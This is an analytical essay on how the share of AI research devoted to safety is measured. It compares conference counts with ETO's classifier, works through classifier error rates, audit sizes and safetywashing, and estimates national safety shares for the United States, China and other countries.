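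The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. The number of these papers at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences among them (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), they made up about 8% of papers in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. Security and safety was the largest category, with 641 papers in 2025, up 23% from 2024.

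The flat line may be partly due to the method. Stanford HAI finds its papers by keyword, then has people check the most ambiguous terms and a language model check the rest. The security keywords it lists include "red teaming" and "fraud detection" but not "alignment" or "jailbreak", the usual word for tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. This list could easily miss a growing share of recent safety papers.

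So the steep rise appears only under the frontier definition, and the whole field's turn to language models explains some of it, but not all. Interpretability counts as safety even when the work is on toy models, and it still grew more than twentyfold in Silva and Oduro's data.

### Why these shares are higher than 2%

ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research for 2018–2023. The conference counts reach 6% to 8%, even though ETO's broad definition should give a higher figure than the frontier definition.

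Much of the gap comes from the dates. From 2019 to 2023 the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215 (0.9%) were about safety. That share is less than half of ETO's figure. Including 2024 raises the conferences' share to 1.9%, while ETO's latest data imply about 3% for the same years. The narrower definition therefore does give a lower share when the periods match. The figures of 6% and 8% are for 2025 and 2026, which ETO doesn't yet cover, and each describes a single year rather than six years pooled together.

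| Count | What it counts | Out of | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad safety | AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | 2% |
| Three conferences | Frontier safety | Accepted papers | 2019–2023 | 0.9% |
| Three conferences | Frontier safety | Accepted papers | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier safety | Accepted papers, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier safety | Accepted papers, ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
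| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI | Accepted papers, four general conferences | 2025 | 8% |
| *Brainrot* | Loosely defined safety | Accepted papers, leading conferences | 2025 | 12% |

The other reason is the denominator, which covers only ten conferences. They accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, and Silva and Oduro's 1,282 safety papers are 6.4% of that. ETO's data imply about 1.8 million AI articles worldwide for 2019–2024, or 300,000 a year on average. The same 1,282 papers would be 0.4% of that yearly average. The true worldwide share must be higher than 0.4%, because people also publish frontier safety research outside these conferences.

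ETO's denominator also includes applied work from hospitals, farms and factories, where researchers have little reason to write about misaligned models. Papers at the leading conferences are mostly about the models themselves, so safety is a more natural subject there.

In the broad counts, safety research makes up 8% to 12% of papers at the conferences and about 3% worldwide, so counting only conference papers roughly triples or quadruples the share. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the conference figures are more recent and Stanford HAI includes privacy research, which ETO mostly leaves out. Still, a ministry that finds a safety share of 3% in a national database should not conclude that its researchers lag behind the 8% at the conferences.

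### What proceedings leave out

Silva and Oduro counted only main-programme papers. They excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of model safety might well appear. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out preprints, which have not gone through peer review. Many preprints are also early versions of conference papers, so including them would risk counting the same work twice.

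Those are reasonable grounds, but safety researchers publish much of their work in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* tries to cover this work more widely. The search started from about 350 known safety papers and gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's total. The two totals can't be compared directly, because Claude applied its own idea of safety and the search favours work connected to the starting papers.

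Even this broader search misses a lot. It relies on citations and arXiv, so it under-represents blog posts and anything else not posted to arXiv. Readers soon noticed that it included nothing from *Distill*, an online journal known for interpretability research. The author also judged most of the papers it found to be insubstantial.

These omissions lower the count of safety papers but not necessarily the safety share, since researchers in every part of AI also write preprints and company reports that never reach a conference. The share is too low only if safety researchers bypass the main proceedings more often than other AI researchers do. That seems likely for topics such as control and scheming, because companies and small nonprofits do much of the work, and their staff don't need conference papers to advance their careers.

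Conference reviewers also affect the share. They reject most submissions, so a rise in safety papers' share of accepted papers could mean that more people are working on safety or that reviewers have come to view the subject more favorably. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on the safety share of all submissions.

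## How accurate the tagging of papers is

Two counts of safety papers can disagree because they define safety differently or because one of the classifiers makes mistakes. A better classifier fixes only the mistakes. One paper-by-paper comparison of two classifications suggests that differences in definition often matter more than mistakes.

### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro looked up the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety or ethics. Of these, 5,446 came from conferences in Silva and Oduro's collection, and they matched 4,317 of those by title. The table shows how their permissive first screen classified each group.

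| Original category | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but they agree on barely a quarter of the safety papers. The stricter second reading would probably lower that share.

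The 31.0% arises because Roytburg and Miller follow an older and broader agenda, in which safety includes robustness, uncertainty (whether a model can tell how likely it is to be wrong), verification (proving that a system stays within set limits) and explainability. They therefore count a paper on keeping an image classifier accurate in fog as safety research, whereas the other dataset counts it as reliability research.

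The 32.1% in general machine learning are harder to interpret, because they are some mixture of mistakes and a further difference in definition, and the comparison can't separate the two. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to avoid actions it has little data about. That is open to dispute, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration, or learning without trying disastrous actions, among its five problems, and Roytburg and Miller drew their keywords from surveys organised around those five. But their safety keywords also include "testing" and "validation", which are common in ordinary machine learning papers.

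Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to safety. Doing so raises the match from 27.3% to 58.3%, which is still far from agreement.

The overlap is also small in the other direction. The screen put 3,172 papers in the safety class, but the percentages in the table imply that only about 680 of them were among the matched papers. Part of the gap arises because Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML. The rest suggests that their keyword search, or the model that filtered the results, excluded many papers that meet the frontier definition.

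Roytburg and Miller's own checks would not detect any of this, although the results look excellent. Two people who labelled a sample of the model's decisions reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, and they agreed with the model 91% and 94% of the time. But people who share a definition can apply it consistently and still disagree with people who use a different one. The sample also contained only papers that had passed the keyword search, so the checks could not detect papers the search had missed.

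In a separate test of the keywords on 225 papers, the safety keywords caught 90.7% of the known safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3%, which is why the model was added. The 90.7% probably overstates how many safety papers the keywords catch, because the known safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

### From wrong labels to a wrong share

Under any one definition, a classifier flags some papers that aren't about safety and overlooks some that are. Both errors enter the share like this:

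**true share = (flagged share × precision) + (unflagged share × miss rate)**

The flagged share is the percentage of papers that the classifier labels as safety research. The miss rate is the fraction of unflagged papers that are actually about safety.

The worldwide figure is 2%, and the documentation for ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* reports a precision of 73%, so correctly flagged papers make up 1.46% of the total (2% × 0.73). If 0.5% of the unflagged papers are about safety, they add 0.49 percentage points (98% × 0.005). The true share is then about 1.95%, close to the 2% figure because the missed papers almost offset the wrongly flagged ones. If 2% of the unflagged papers are about safety, they add 1.96 points and the true share is about 3.4%.

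The true share of AI research that addresses safety depends heavily on whether safety papers make up one in 200 of the papers the classifier didn't flag, or one in 50. There are 49 unflagged papers for every flagged one, so raising this miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point changes the true share about as much as raising precision by five points. If a classifier flagged 2% of 1.8 million AI articles, a miss rate of 2% would mean about 35,000 overlooked safety papers, nearly as many as the 36,000 flagged ones.

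In this example, a miss rate of 0.5% means a recall of 75%, and a miss rate of 2% means a recall of 43%. ETO reports a recall of 79.8%, which would put the miss rate below 0.4% and the true share at about 1.8%. But ETO measured this recall on a very different mixture of papers, so it does not apply to AI research as a whole.

### What the published scores imply

ETO doesn't state what fraction of its validation papers were about safety, but its scores are enough to calculate it. The F1 score for safety papers is 76.3%. The macro-averaged F1 of 82.5% is the plain average of that score and the F1 for all other papers, so the F1 for other papers must be 88.7%. Apart from rounding, only one mixture of papers fits all of these scores. The table gives that mixture per 1,000 validation papers. ETO has not published these numbers, which are reconstructed from its scores.

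| | Flagged as safety | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Other papers | 91 | 600 | 691 |
| All papers | 338 | 662 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation papers were about safety, and the classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the 691 others, or 13%.

The 13% false positive rate can't apply to AI research in general, because the classifier would then flag about 13% of all AI papers even if none were about safety. It flags only about 2%, so it wrongly flags at most about 2% of the papers that aren't about safety, and fewer if any of its flags are right.

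This is likely because ETO took many of its labelled papers from sources close to safety research, so even the papers that weren't about safety were often on related topics. An AI paper about crop yields is much easier to reject.

The precision of 73% therefore doesn't carry over to the full database, where it could be higher or lower. With 2% of papers flagged, precision would be about 75% if 0.5% of the papers on other subjects were wrongly flagged, and about 51% if 1% were. Recall doesn't carry over either. It is probably lower in the full database, because a paper from a safety workshop usually states its subject explicitly, while a medical imaging paper that spends half its length on unwanted bias may not.

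An F1 score from one sample is also hard to apply to another because it depends on how common the positive class is. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give an example from R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 69%, and five of the 21 models they tested scored lower. By the same formula, a classifier that flagged every paper as safety research would have an F1 of 47% on a sample where 31% of papers are about safety, but only 4% on one where 2% are.

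The validation sample is also small. ETO set aside 15% of its data overall for validation. If it set aside the same share of its hand-labelled papers, the validation scores are based on about 420 papers, of which about 130 were about safety. Chance alone would make both precision and recall uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

The labels are another weak point. Other researchers who relabelled some of the papers matched only 75% of the original labels. If safety papers also made up about 31% of that sample, kappa would be only about 0.41. In the reconstruction above, the classifier matches the original labels on about 85% of papers, ten points more than those researchers did. It may have learned the habits of particular annotators along with the definition, though its papers could also have been easier to label.

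### How large an audit would have to be

A random audit would fix most of this. Auditors would sample from all AI papers, including those that look unrelated to safety, and read them without seeing the classifier's labels. Outsiders could do it because ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* gives each paper's label.

It is better to sample flagged and unflagged papers separately, because a single random sample of 1,000 papers would include only about 20 flagged ones. Reading 400 flagged papers would establish precision to within about four percentage points, which leaves an error of less than 0.1 points in the overall share. The unflagged papers need a much larger sample.

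| Unflagged papers read | Safety papers found if the miss rate is 0.5% | Safety papers found if it is 2% | Margin of error in the true share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4 | Too wide to be useful |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 100 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Checking a thousand papers is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. Measuring the share to within 0.2 points would take about 5,000 papers, and that is enough only if the miss rate turns out to be low. At a minute per title and abstract, one person would need about 90 hours to check 5,400 papers. Comparing countries or years would require a separate sample for each.

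The readers would have to be very careful, because if they mistakenly marked 1% of ordinary papers as safety research, they would report about 50 overlooked papers among 5,000 even if the classifier had overlooked none. The estimated share would then rise by one percentage point. An error of that size is quite possible, given how often trained annotators disagreed about ETO's definition. Several people should therefore reread every unflagged paper that anyone marks as safety research, which adds little work because there won't be many.

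### Checking one model against another

Silva and Oduro tested their labels differently. They gave a sample of the papers they had labeled with DeepSeek models to Gemma 4, a model from another family, with the same instructions. On the first reading, to identify possible safety or ethics research, the models agreed on 98% of papers, with a kappa of 0.89. On the second, to judge whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper, they agreed on 85%, but kappa was only 0.46.

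Those two numbers for the second reading look contradictory. The formula for kappa shows how both can be right. Chance agreement in it depends on how often each labeller uses each label:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

DeepSeek confirmed about 77% of the papers that reached the second reading. Silva and Oduro don't give Gemma's rate, but it must have been about 91% for kappa to be 0.46. Two models that confirmed papers at random at those rates would agree on about 72 papers in every 100. DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on 85, which is 13 more than chance out of a possible 28 more, and 13 ÷ 28 is 0.46.

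Silva and Oduro attribute the low kappa to the high share of papers that pass, and they also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels. The high pass rate explains only part of the low kappa. If both models had confirmed 77% of papers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been about 0.58. The actual kappa was lower because Gemma confirmed more papers than DeepSeek. Almost all of the disagreements must be papers that DeepSeek rejected and Gemma would have confirmed. If Gemma had done the second reading, the number of confirmed papers, safety and ethics together, would have been nearly a fifth higher.

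One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On the second reading, the author agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter count. On the first screen, the author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that DeepSeek had kept but the author would have dropped, such as papers about bias in the statistical sense. The screen therefore seems to let in too many papers, as its designers intended.

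This check is weaker than it looks because one author did all the labelling and nobody read the papers on which both models agreed. The screening sample also covered only 200 of the 60,916 papers that the screen dropped. None of the 200 had been dropped wrongly, but the rate across all dropped papers could still be 1.5% or more, and 1.5% would mean about 900 missing safety and ethics papers.

Even so, Gemma's agreement is better evidence than the close match between this study and the three-conference dataset, which both rely on DeepSeek models. Comparing against Gemma's tags might reveal an error that DeepSeek's models share, but not a problem with the instructions, since Gemma followed the same ones.

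### When the words change

An unchanged classifier can also become less accurate as the papers change, which is called *label drift*. The simplest cause is new vocabulary, which is the weakness of ETO's 2023 classifier. A language model that reads every year's papers with the same instructions largely avoids this problem. It can also use context to distinguish the senses of a word such as "alignment", which in computer vision often means lining up two images.

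Tagging is more prone to error when authors change how they describe their work. For example, a team might spend years on methods for detecting unusual inputs, describing the goal as more reliable predictions in its 2020 abstracts and as safer language models in its 2025 abstracts. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts could count the later papers as safety research but not the earlier ones, though the methods are much the same. Authors have a reason to change their descriptions this way if reviewers and funders become more interested in safety. Reading the full text would help, and Silva and Oduro plan to recode some of their papers that way.

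### Capability gains presented as safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a more serious version of the same problem. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then scored the same models on tests that researchers use to measure safety, and calculated how closely the models' safety ranking matched their capability ranking. For tests on images, they used image models, with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test as the capability score.

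| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising naturally confusing photographs | 98% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on oversight | 89% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, also used in research on oversight | 78% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
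| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A team could therefore raise its score on any of the first four tests just by training a larger model. The negative figure for biosecurity means more capable models contain more information that could help someone build a weapon.

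A tagging model can't detect this. If an abstract reports better alignment with human preferences, the model labels the paper as alignment training, as instructed. A human auditor reading the same abstract would probably agree, so neither precision nor kappa would fall.

Silva and Oduro's topic counts give a rough idea of how many papers are exposed. Alignment training and scalable oversight, the topics closest to MT-Bench, QuALITY and GPQA, make up 511 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 23%. These papers aren't necessarily about capabilities, since a paper on either topic may measure something else. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up another 25%, and scores on the jailbreak tests common in that work did not rise with capability. The analysis didn't cover interpretability, the largest topic. Silva and Oduro also cite this research as a reason for putting general reliability in its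 own class, so their frontier count should be less exposed than a broad one.

The individual correlations deserve some caution. They come from models available in 2024. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that the correlation depends on how a test is scored. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Specificity, the fraction of harmless records that a model labels as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, compared with 0.85 on the first nine models they tried.

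Ren and colleagues also give an example of a term changing meaning. They report that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and improving their performance in mathematics. Because the term once referred to a safety problem, the classifier may count these capability papers as safety research if its instructions don't reflect the new usage.

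### Papers written with AI

AI tools have made papers much easier to write, so paper counts have become a worse measure of effort. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, writes that arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Gault (2026) gives the sixfold growth for computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the totals because, unless other fields shrank, computer science would have had to be less than a fifth of submissions in 2024.

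On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. In the announcement, which Gault quotes, arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written papers. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The extra papers produced with AI tools add to the counts of both safety papers and all AI papers, so they change the safety share only if they are more or less common in safety than in the rest of AI research. Suppose a database contains 100,000 AI papers, of which 3,000 are about safety, and AI tools add another 20,000. If 600 of the new papers are about safety, the share stays at 3%. If 1,600 are, it rises to 3.8%, and if none are, it falls to 2.5%. arXiv's totals don't separate safety papers from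 the rest, so they can't show which case is closest. Safety research on language models may be easier to produce this way than most research, since experiments on a chatbot don't require a laboratory or patients, but the same is true of much other research on language models.

The raw number of safety papers is a less reliable measure of research effort than the share. A doubling between 2024 and 2026 would once have meant that many more people were working on safety, or that they were working harder. Now it could mean that the same people are using AI tools to write twice as many papers. Conference counts are less affected because reviewers reject most submissions, but authors can also use these tools on papers that are accepted.

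arXiv's efforts to control the flood create breaks of their own. Since late 2025 it has generally required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, as The Decoder notes. ETO's definition of safety research includes reviews, so its count for 2026 could lose some safety papers that it would have included in 2024. Its published figures stop at 2024 and so predate both this rule and the monthly limit, but later releases will have to deal with them.

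### False gaps and false trends

A uniform error rate in tagging distorts comparisons only to a limited extent, but a rate that differs between countries or years can create a false difference or hide a real one. The table shows three hypothetical cases.

| | True safety share | Safety papers the classifier finds | Other papers it wrongly flags | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 3% | 80% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
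| Country D | 3% | 60% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier year, vocabulary changes | 2% | 80% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Later year, vocabulary changes | 3% | 55% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Earlier year, "safety" becomes popular | 3% | 80% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Later year, "safety" becomes popular | 3% | 80% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

Countries C and D devote the same share of their AI research to safety, but C appears to devote a share about a quarter larger. This could happen if D's researchers favour topics or phrases that were rare in the classifier's training data. A minister in D might respond by funding safety research that the country is already doing.

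In the second case, safety's share rises by half, but the classifier misses more of the newer safety papers, so the published share doesn't change. In the third, only the way authors describe their work changes. One more in every hundred non-safety papers now reads like safety research, so the published share grows by a third.

The errors behind these cases are small by the standards of the field, where a classifier that wrongly flags only 1.5% of non-safety papers would look excellent. But when only 3% of papers are about safety, a change of one percentage point in that error rate looks like a major shift in research priorities.

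If auditors have measured both error rates for a country, they can undo the distortion:

**true share = (flagged share − wrongly flagged rate) ÷ (recall − wrongly flagged rate)**

For country D, the corrected share is (2.3% − 0.5%) ÷ (60% − 0.5%), or 3%. The correction works only with rates measured for that country and period, since applying country C's recall to D would leave the false gap between them in place.

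Even when error rates are the same for every country, they make countries look more alike than they are, though they don't change the ranking. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of safety papers everywhere and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If the world's true safety share is 2%, a country with a true share of 3% has a specialisation index of 1.5, but the flagged papers would give it 1.38. A country with a true share of 1% would score 0.62 instead of 0.5.

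## Comparing countries by their papers

The United States publishes more AI safety research than any other country. Among the ten countries that publish the most AI papers, it also devotes the largest share of its AI research to safety. ETO reports the number of safety papers from each country but not their share of the country's AI research, so the share has to be calculated.

### Safety shares for 2019–2024

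For 2019–2024, ETO lists the ten countries with the most AI safety articles and, on a separate page, the ten with the most AI articles overall. Nine countries appear on both lists. The table combines the two lists and compares each country's safety share with the world's, which is about 3.1%.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | World share | AI articles | Safety share | Specialisation index |
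|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 44,181 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | Under 40,424 | Over 2.9% | Over 0.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 40,424 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 42,216 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
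| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

Australia is not among the ten largest producers of AI articles, so it must have published fewer than France, which is tenth. Its safety share is therefore above 2.9% and could be higher than America's. South Korea published 47,772 AI articles but is not on the safety list, so it must have fewer safety articles than Japan and a safety share below 2%.

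China ranks second in the number of safety articles but second to last in this table by the share of its AI research that addresses safety. Some international rankings don't separate these two measures. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), for example, scores countries on their safety publications and patents, and treats a high score as a sign of both research attention and research capability. China's numbers suggest that it has plenty of capability but doesn't give safety much attention relative to the size of its AI research.

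Small differences in the table mean little. ETO's classifier may well detect a larger fraction of one country's safety papers than of another's, and that alone could produce the gap between Canada's 3.4% and France's 2.9%. It is much less likely to explain why America's share is three times China's. Errors that are the same in every country would only make the gap between America and China look smaller than it is.

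Part of the gap reflects who does the research. The same two pages list the companies with the most articles. The American companies, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, together published 968 safety articles and 13,130 AI articles, a safety share of 7.4%. The Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, published 363 safety articles and 8,882 AI articles, a share of 4.1%. The American companies' share is 1.8 times the Chinese companies', compared with three times for the countries as a whole.

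Safety shares also differ a lot between Chinese institutions. Tsinghua University's is 4.1%, not far below the American average, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the world's largest producer of AI articles, has a share of 1.9%. China's state electricity company, State Grid, published more AI articles than Meta but isn't among the ten companies with the most safety articles. A country where many engineers apply AI to power lines will have a lower safety share than one where most AI papers are about the models themselves, even if model builders in both countries care equally about safety.

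### How quickly the shares are changing

The safety shares changed greatly over the six years, which the totals do not show. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles in all nine countries, so the safety share rose in each. The table shows what each country's share would have been at the start and end of the period if both numbers had grown at steady rates.

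| Country | Estimated safety share, 2019 | Estimated safety share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| United Kingdom | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Japan | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| India | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| China | 0.9% | 1.9% |

On these estimates, America's safety share was more than four times China's in 2019 and about two and a half times as large in 2024. By then, Germany's share had nearly caught up with America's. China published about 2,100 safety articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, but China's total for the six years is little more than half of America's.

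India's growth of 1,481% is so high mainly because it started from roughly 65 articles in 2019. Even so, about a thousand articles in 2024 is a substantial number, and India's share had probably overtaken China's by then. These figures are approximate because growth is uneven and ETO's counts for 2024 are probably incomplete.

### Highly cited papers

ETO also ranks countries by their number of top-cited articles, which are the most-cited 10% of each year's safety articles. The United States has 1,643 of these (30% of the total), followed by China with 916 (16%), the United Kingdom with 313 (6%) and Germany with 264 (5%). Australia, Canada and Singapore come next. India ranks fifth by number of safety articles but ties with Italy for eighth here.

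About 14% of American safety articles are top-cited, and China's share is nearly the same. Australia's is 19% and India's is 4%. If citations are a fair guide to readership, these figures don't support the idea that China's large output consists mostly of unread papers.

China has 33% of the top-cited articles in AI as a whole, and America has 24%. China's share of top-cited safety articles is therefore only half its share of top-cited AI articles, the same ratio as for all articles. America's ratio drops from 1.5 for all articles to 1.25 for top-cited ones, because its share of AI research in general is higher among highly cited articles.

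### A check against earlier figures

Using data from ETO's first release, the news site Semafor reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 8,600, were about safety. The share for China was 1%.

The shares calculated above, 4.5% and 1.5%, are close to those, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In its first release, ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017–2022, 40% of them with American authors and 12% with Chinese authors. It also counted about 1.2 million AI articles from the same period, 18% with American authors and 25% with Chinese authors. That makes America's safety share about 5.6% and China's about 1.2%.

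The share of American AI articles that address safety appears to have fallen since then from 5.6% to 4.5%, and America's specialisation index from 2.2 to 1.5. China's index has stayed at about 0.5. But America's safety articles have grown faster than its AI articles, which should have raised its share. The apparent fall therefore suggests a change in the data rather than a loss of interest in safety among American researchers.

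### Why the releases can't be chained

ETO has published three sets of national figures, each covering six years. The article counts for the first two sets are approximate because each is a rounded percentage multiplied by a rounded total.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles worldwide | 30,000 | 45,000 | 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,829 |
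| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | 3,600 | 5,400 | 6,772 |
| American share of top-cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |

Going by the American shares, the country's lead in safety research nearly halved within two releases. Some of the decline is real, since safety research grew faster in each of the other nine countries on the list. But slower growth can't explain why the *number* of American articles fell. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers published considerably more, so the number should have gone up.

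The growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many articles went missing. If American safety research grew steadily by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and at the same rate the year before, the latest data would contain about 10,700 American safety articles for 2018–2023. The previous release had 13,500 for the same years, so about a fifth of them are no longer in the American total.

The missing US articles are probably still in the database, because the worldwide total kept growing. The number of articles ETO can assign to the United States seems to have changed. According to ETO, its software uses a model to match the affiliation printed on a paper to an organisation. If that organisation is in the Research Organization Registry, a public directory, the software uses the country listed there. Otherwise it uses the model's guess at the country. If neither provides a country, the field stays empty.

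ETO updated both the matching model and its data sources on October 16, 2025. Its change log lists no other such change since the first release, so the update can explain at most one of the two drops in America's share, and ETO has not explained the other.

Between the first two releases, America's share fell by ten points, while China's didn't change and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%. Those ten points must have gone either to the rest of the world or to no country. The second seems more likely, because it is hard to see why countries outside the United States, China and Europe would suddenly have gained a tenth of the world's safety research.

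Trends should therefore be calculated from a single release. This is possible because ETO publishes annual counts by country and field and flags the years it considers materially complete. A ministry that quoted its world share from the 2024 release should recalculate that share from the newer release before comparing it with a new figure.

### Articles without a country

ETO includes articles with no known country in its worldwide totals but not in any national count. In its database, 28% of distinct organisations have no country. The fraction of articles affected is probably much smaller, because a misspelled department name that appears once counts as one organisation, the same as Stanford.

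The published totals allow a rough check of whether safety articles have no country listed as often as other AI articles do. The nine countries with a calculated share have a combined 30,610 safety articles out of about 1.24 million AI articles, or 2.5%. The world's share is 3.1%. If both figures are correct, about 4% of the remaining AI articles must be about safety, almost as high a share as America's.

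Those remaining articles include South Korea's, with a safety share below 2%, and those of dozens of countries with small research systems. These smaller countries would need unusually high safety shares to bring the average to 4%. More plausibly, safety articles lack a recorded country more often than other AI articles do, possibly because more of them are preprints, whose records often leave out the authors' employers.

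If so, the national safety shares in the table are somewhat too low, and so are the specialisation indices, because each compares a country that has lost safety articles with a world that has not. Comparing countries with the nine-country share of 2.5% instead partly corrects for this. It raises America's index from 1.5 to 1.8 and China's from 0.5 to 0.6, without changing the ranking. America's share is probably the most understated, because America lost articles between releases and China didn't. The first release's 5.6% may be closer to the truth than 4.5%.

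### Research published only in Chinese

ETO's English-only rule and its loss of Chinese sources matter a great deal for China's figures, because Chinese is the most common language in academic publishing after English. Yet Japanese is the most common non-English language for titles in ETO's database, at 5%, which suggests that much Chinese-language work is missing.

The restrictions on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest provider of digitised research, are the best documented part of this. The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians described them in *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). China's internet regulator imposed new oversight requirements in March 2023, and from April 1 CNKI suspended full-text downloads of four types of content, including dissertations and conference proceedings. Library subscribers could download dissertations and conference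 proceedings again by April 2024, according to *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023, since updated), published by East View, which distributes CNKI in North America and the United Kingdom. But being able to download a thesis through a library doesn't give a research group the millions of records it needs in bulk, and ETO's documentation still describes the Chinese sources as inaccessible.

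The loss of Chinese-language sources also affects anyone who gets ETO's numbers second-hand. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) said that the national AI counts from ETO's parent centre covered work in English and Chinese. The next edition, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), says they cover only articles with English titles or abstracts and warns that many Chinese journals are missing. Someone comparing China's AI totals across the two editions might mistake a change in coverage for a change in research.

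These gaps almost certainly lower China's measured share of the world's safety papers, since the count leaves out any safety paper published only in Chinese. They could raise or lower China's measured *safety share*, depending on whether safety is less or more common in the missing papers than in the ones ETO counts.

Safety may be rarer in Chinese-language papers, which would put China's true share below 1.5%. Chinese researchers who study language models often want an international audience and write in English, while an engineer who uses AI to inspect bridges may be happy with a domestic journal. But work aimed at Chinese regulators and standards bodies is more likely to be in Chinese, and some of it is about safety. Toner and Acharya's earlier search with Chinese keywords found no additional clusters, which is slight evidence against a large separate literature on safety in Chinese.

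The missing papers would have to be very unusual to change the comparison between countries much. Suppose ETO is missing 100,000 Chinese AI articles from these six years. China's share falls to 1.3% if 0.5% of them are about safety, and rises to 1.7% if 3% are. For China to reach the world average, more than 10% of the missing articles would have to be about safety, over twice the American share.

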